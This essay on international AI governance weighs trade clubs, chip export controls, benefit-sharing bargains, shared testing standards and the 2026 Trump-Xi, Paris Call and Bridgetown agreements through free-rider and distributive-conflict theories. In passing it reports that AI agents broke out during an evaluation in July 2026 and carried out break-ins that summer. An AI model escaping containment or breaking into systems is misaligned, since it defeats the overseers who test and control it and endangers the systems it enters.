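In this example, six countries trade with one another. Each is 3 worse off if it adopts a rule than if it free-rides. A tariff makes the country that imposes it 0.25 better off and its target 1 worse off. Club members adopt the rule and put tariffs on outsiders. The table shows what a country gains by joining the club.

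| Other countries already in the club | Gain from joining if outsiders accept the tariffs | Gain from joining if outsiders retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.75 | −6.75 |
| 1 | −1 | −5.25 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −3.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −2.25 |
| 4 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.75 |

If outsiders don't retaliate against the club's tariffs, a club of three grows to include every country, but a club of two breaks up. A country that joins three others escapes three tariffs, gains 0.5 from its own tariffs on the two remaining outsiders and loses 3 by following the rule. If outsiders do retaliate, joining ends some trade wars and starts others, and a country gains only if all five others are already members.

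Nordhaus assumed that every country would agree in advance not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that such a promise is credible, since fear of retaliation is what keeps tariffs down. They conclude that linking trade to a public good is at best risky. In their laboratory experiments, a partial remedy was to have the link take effect only after enough players had voted for it. Groups then tried the link less often than when a single player could impose it on everyone, but they also failed less often and usually did better. A treaty can do the same by coming into force only once its membership has passed the tipping point.

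### Chip controls as a club that China cannot join

Cutting off access to chips could be a stronger penalty than tariffs, because so few companies make chips that a club could easily block sales to outsiders. Aarne and Petrie note that no country, including the United States, has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. The United States therefore needs partners such as Taiwan and the Netherlands to help keep chips from outsiders, and those partners lose sales when they help. Chatham House describes an American-led coalition called Pax Silica, based on shared interests in secure supply chains and economic advantage. The coalition could provide a club's first members, but they would need a safety rule to follow.

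Nordhaus's climate club lifts its tariffs on a country that adopts the carbon price, but the US chip export controls would still apply to China if it adopted every American safety rule, because they also aim to keep China behind. The H200 arrangement of December 2025 gave some Chinese buyers access in exchange for 25% of the proceeds, with no safety condition. The controls therefore give China no reason to restrain its developers and a strong reason to make its own chips.

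This kind of penalty also weakens as the excluded country learns to make its own chips. Suppose imported chips are worth 10 a year to a country and the club's safety rule would cost it 3. If its own factories can replace 40% of the imports, exclusion costs it 6, so it should still join. Once they can replace more than 70%, exclusion costs it less than 3, so it does better by staying out. If the United States wants to trade chips for restraint, it will get a better deal before Chinese factories catch up.

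China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it expanded its controls on exports of rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need, and within weeks China and the United States suspended their newest trade restrictions. In Barrett and Dannenberg's terms, the two largest economies were in the right-hand column of the table, where a club is much harder to start.

### Sharing benefits in return for restraint

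Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them, and in return countries with nuclear technology help them use it for peaceful purposes. Stafford and Trager (2022) apply this bargain to AI in a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*. They count about 40 countries that could develop nuclear weapons and nine that have. They attribute part of the difference to help with civilian nuclear technology, though American and Soviet protection of allies also mattered. Some critics believe that the help spread the means to build weapons.

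Stafford and Trager explain why a leader might share technology instead of paying cash. If the leader promises yearly payments, the laggard refuses the deal because it expects them to stop once it has fallen too far behind to be a threat. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, and this threat gives the leader a reason to go on sharing. Their model does not require either side to monitor the other's compliance perfectly.

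A deal requires the right gap between the leader and the laggard, at least when winning the race is worth a lot. If the laggard is too far behind, the leader has no need to offer anything. If it is nearly level, it would presumably rather try to win. China's lag of perhaps 6 to 12 months could fall in the right range, but nobody knows how to convert months into the model's units.

Sharing technology in exchange for commitments works less well for AI than for nuclear technology. A country can run a nuclear power station without learning to build a bomb, especially under inspection, but a method that makes a model better at medicine may also make it better at hacking. Leading countries would have to share finished medical tools and withhold the training methods. Chinese companies also already get some American technology by copying American models, without promising anything in return. A leading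 country would have to stop such copying before its offer to share became much of an incentive.

The United States government does not own the AI systems it would be sharing. If Washington promised China a system for designing drugs, the company that built it would want payment, and in the distributive view the company could block the deal. Countries that only import AI would be easier partners. They have little to give up in the AI race, but some could refuse to host data centres for developers evading the limits.

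### Common tests and loose declarations

Shared testing standards reward compliance with market access. Barrett and Dannenberg point to MARPOL, the international agreement on pollution from ships, which spread a new technical standard for oil tankers. Coastal states had good reason to turn unsafe tankers away, and once enough ports refused an owner's ships, the owner had to meet the standard everywhere.

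The same could happen with AI models. If a test costs a developer 12 and each of ten countries is worth 5 in profit, the developer will give up two countries that require the test, but will take the test if three require it. Once its model passes, it can sell in all ten. Requiring the test works under any of the three views, because a country that keeps out an untested model mainly protects its own hospitals and banks. Developers may like a shared test, since one test is cheaper than ten.

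Port controls are a poor analogy for the rest of the problem. A country that can turn away a tanker can hardly stop people from downloading an open-weight model. A test at the border also misses models that developers use only internally, such as the OpenAI agents that broke out during an evaluation in July 2026. The European Union has already tried to use the size of its market to set the standard, but Chatham House finds that the "Brussels effect", in which other countries copy European rules, has yet to appear in AI.

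Declarations commit governments to even less. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, explains why governments may still prefer them, using models in which a demanding treaty attracts few members and a modest one attracts many. In the earlier climate example, where each unit cut brings 3 to every country and each further unit costs more, four countries acting as a group would cut 12 units each. If one quit, it would cut only 3, the other three would cut 9 each, and the quitter would be 13.5 better off. A member of a group of three gains nothing by quitting, so three is the largest stable group.

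A treaty among three countries would be a failure for climate policy, but an AI treaty of that size could include the United States and China, which build nearly all of the most capable models. This is the best argument from free-rider theory for a deep agreement between those two countries before a shallow one among 190 governments. A careless outsider does more harm in AI than in climate policy, though, so the three members would also need to keep advanced chips away from anyone who refused the limits.

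Harstad also warns that the prospect of a treaty can reduce effort beforehand. A country that has already built wind farms can meet a tight emissions limit more easily, so negotiators give it one, and countries that foresee this build fewer wind farms. Other countries might similarly expect a government that bought AI inspection equipment early to submit to inspection first. Longer agreements reduce the problem in climate policy, but a ten-year AI limit would probably be out of date within a year.

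### Why Montreal worked better than Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the world has almost stopped making CFCs. The Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gases, lost its largest emitter, and global emissions kept rising.

Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. DuPont and its competitors could develop substitutes and sell them at higher prices, so a worldwide limit threatened them less than it first seemed, and DuPont supported one in 1986. The Montreal Protocol also banned trade in CFCs between members and outsiders. A 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner, cited by Barrett and Dannenberg, found that because of this ban, early adoption by some countries led others to adopt. In 1990 members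 set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that unilateral limits would bring the United States over $1.3 trillion in benefits and cost $21 billion, so acting alone would also have been worthwhile for the country.

| | Montreal | Kyoto | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | No | Yes, for advanced chips and the most capable models |
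| Substitutes for the dangerous product | Yes, within a few years | Costly at the time | None yet |
| Trade penalty for staying out | Yes | No | Possible through chips, but not tied to safety |
| Producers that gain from the rule | Yes | Few | Perhaps the leading developers |
| Large countries gain by acting alone | Yes, clearly | Doubtful | Disputed |

AI is most like the Montreal Protocol's case in that there are few producers. Even fewer companies make advanced chips than made CFCs, which gives governments a narrower point of control. The largest difference is that DuPont could sell its customers a safer refrigerant, whereas no developer can sell a safe alternative to a powerful model unless somebody works out how to make powerful models safe. Requiring safeguards above a capability threshold would create a similar commercial opportunity, because a company with better safeguards could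 sell models that its rivals could not. A cap on computing power would give chip makers no such opportunity to make up for lost sales.

Both main views can explain the Montreal Protocol's success. Free-rider theorists credit its ban on trade with non-members, while scholars of distributive conflict credit DuPont's support. The protocol had both, so it doesn't show whether an AI treaty could succeed with only one of them.

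### Washington, Shenzhen, Paris and Bridgetown

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. The official Chinese list of results from Washington, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, republished by China Military, includes a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). Trump said he would leave AI regulation where it was. The White House also reported an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

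Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most specific result was that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, as Bessent told CNBC, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) reports that Bessent said this had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. But neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

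The shared-danger view best explains why an agreement would cover human control of AI systems that could start a war. A system that starts a war on its own endangers the country that owns it, so each government has a reason to keep humans in charge whatever the other does. The distributive view is also consistent with such an agreement, because few companies would lose from it. Nobody can verify compliance, but verification is unnecessary if each side would keep humans in charge anyway.

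The United States and China have gone further on tariffs than on AI. In September they arranged $30 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts, and in November they discussed about $60 billion. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that cooperation on trade is easier than on public goods because each pair of countries can reward and punish one another directly. An AI limit between the two countries would also involve only one pair, so the number of players cannot explain the difference. Visibility might explain it, because a tariff is public and a government can restore it overnight, while a secret training run is hard to see and its results are hard to undo. But tariff cuts also please exporters in both countries, so the distributive view explains the difference too.

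On November 9, France gathered signatures for the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta appear on neither list.

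The signatories promised common methods for evaluating models, a public store of results and faster warnings about incidents. Developers committed to being able to shut down models they control, even during training. They agreed to outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The Dutch text, unlike the Canadian one, includes verification among the areas where signatories want quick results. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

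Governments evidently will sign an agreement without the two leading powers, which counts against the strong free-rider view. Britain is the most notable signatory, since it had refused to sign the Paris declaration of 2025. But signing required little sacrifice, as free-rider theory would expect of an agreement without penalties. The wording also reflects concern for potential losers. The sentence that recognizes the danger of people stripping the safeguards from models also protects the benefits of open-weight development. Mistral and Hugging Face, which depend on that development, both signed.

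At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for the most capable systems and common ways to verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Participants in Bridgetown also asked for shared regional pools of AI chips for the Global South. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, this would share a technology's benefits, but it includes no matching promise of restraint.

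A shallow framework is possible by late 2027. Chatham House argues that the UN's need for consensus weakens agreements to terms every government will accept, and that the UN generally cannot override governments on technology. It expects that durable rules may come only after a crisis. The summer's break-ins by AI agents may have helped bring about the September incident channel, but they did not lead to limits on anyone's development.

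The result will help distinguish the two views if the framework includes oversight that would affect American and Chinese companies. Free-rider theory predicts that both governments will demand reliable inspection first. The distributive view predicts that the American position will depend on who is winning at home. In September, Trump brought together executives who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The heads of Nvidia and Meta still wanted to go at full speed. A government that relies mainly on self-regulation has little to offer in international negotiations.

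### Getting a treaty ratified and keeping it

A formal treaty needs 67 votes in the US Senate, so with 55 Democrats it would need at least 12 Republicans. A president can avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, but the next president can drop it, as Trump dropped the Paris Agreement. Harstad observes that a country decides once whether to join a treaty but decides every day whether to comply, and its partners will keep complying until they notice that it has stopped. Lobbyists who lose the ratification vote therefore still have many chances to weaken the treaty.

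This is a reason to begin with domestic law. The AI Futures Project's earlier plan put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. By August 2026 it thought it might be better to start at home and try to extend the rules abroad later. A country that already audits its developers would have trained inspectors and records to show a treaty partner. Its companies would also have paid much of the cost of complying, so they would benefit from a treaty that put the same duties on foreign rivals.

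Some treaty designs would also win over potential opponents. If a chip club admitted any country that kept the safety rule, each new member would be a new market for Nvidia, so the company would have a reason to support the club's growth, whereas it has a reason to oppose the present controls. A treaty that came into force only after China had ratified it would reassure American developers that they would not be slowing down alone, but like any conditional rule, it might never take effect.

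Money can help, as it did in the ozone treaty. Members could pay chip makers to add the processors that certify compliance, which would make some of the industry suppliers to the agreement. Rules built into the chips would be harder for the next government to repeal, because it would need the other members' consent to change them. Aarne and Petrie see this as an advantage, but voters who elected a government to change the rules might disagree.

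The table gives the conditions under which each type of agreement is feasible, depending on which view is right.

| Agreement | If free-riding is the obstacle | If danger is shared | If conflict at home is the obstacle | Nearest thing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified limits on training | Feasible if inspectors catch cheats quickly | Feasible with slower inspections | Feasible only if developers and chip makers cannot block it | None |
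| Club with trade penalties | Feasible if members control the chips and outsiders cannot retaliate effectively | Hardly needed between governments that fear the same danger | Feasible if it brings members' industries new customers | Chip export controls, without a way to join |
| Benefits in return for restraint | Feasible if the laggard is neither too close nor too far behind | Feasible, and cheaper for the leader | Feasible if someone pays the companies that share | Bridgetown's request for chips, without the restraint |
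| Common testing standards | Feasible if a few large markets require them | Feasible | Feasible where developers prefer one test to many | The Paris Call's shared evaluation framework |
| Loose declarations | Feasible, but with little effect | Feasible, and useful for building trust | Feasible because nobody at home loses much | The Paris Call and the Shenzhen understanding on weapons |
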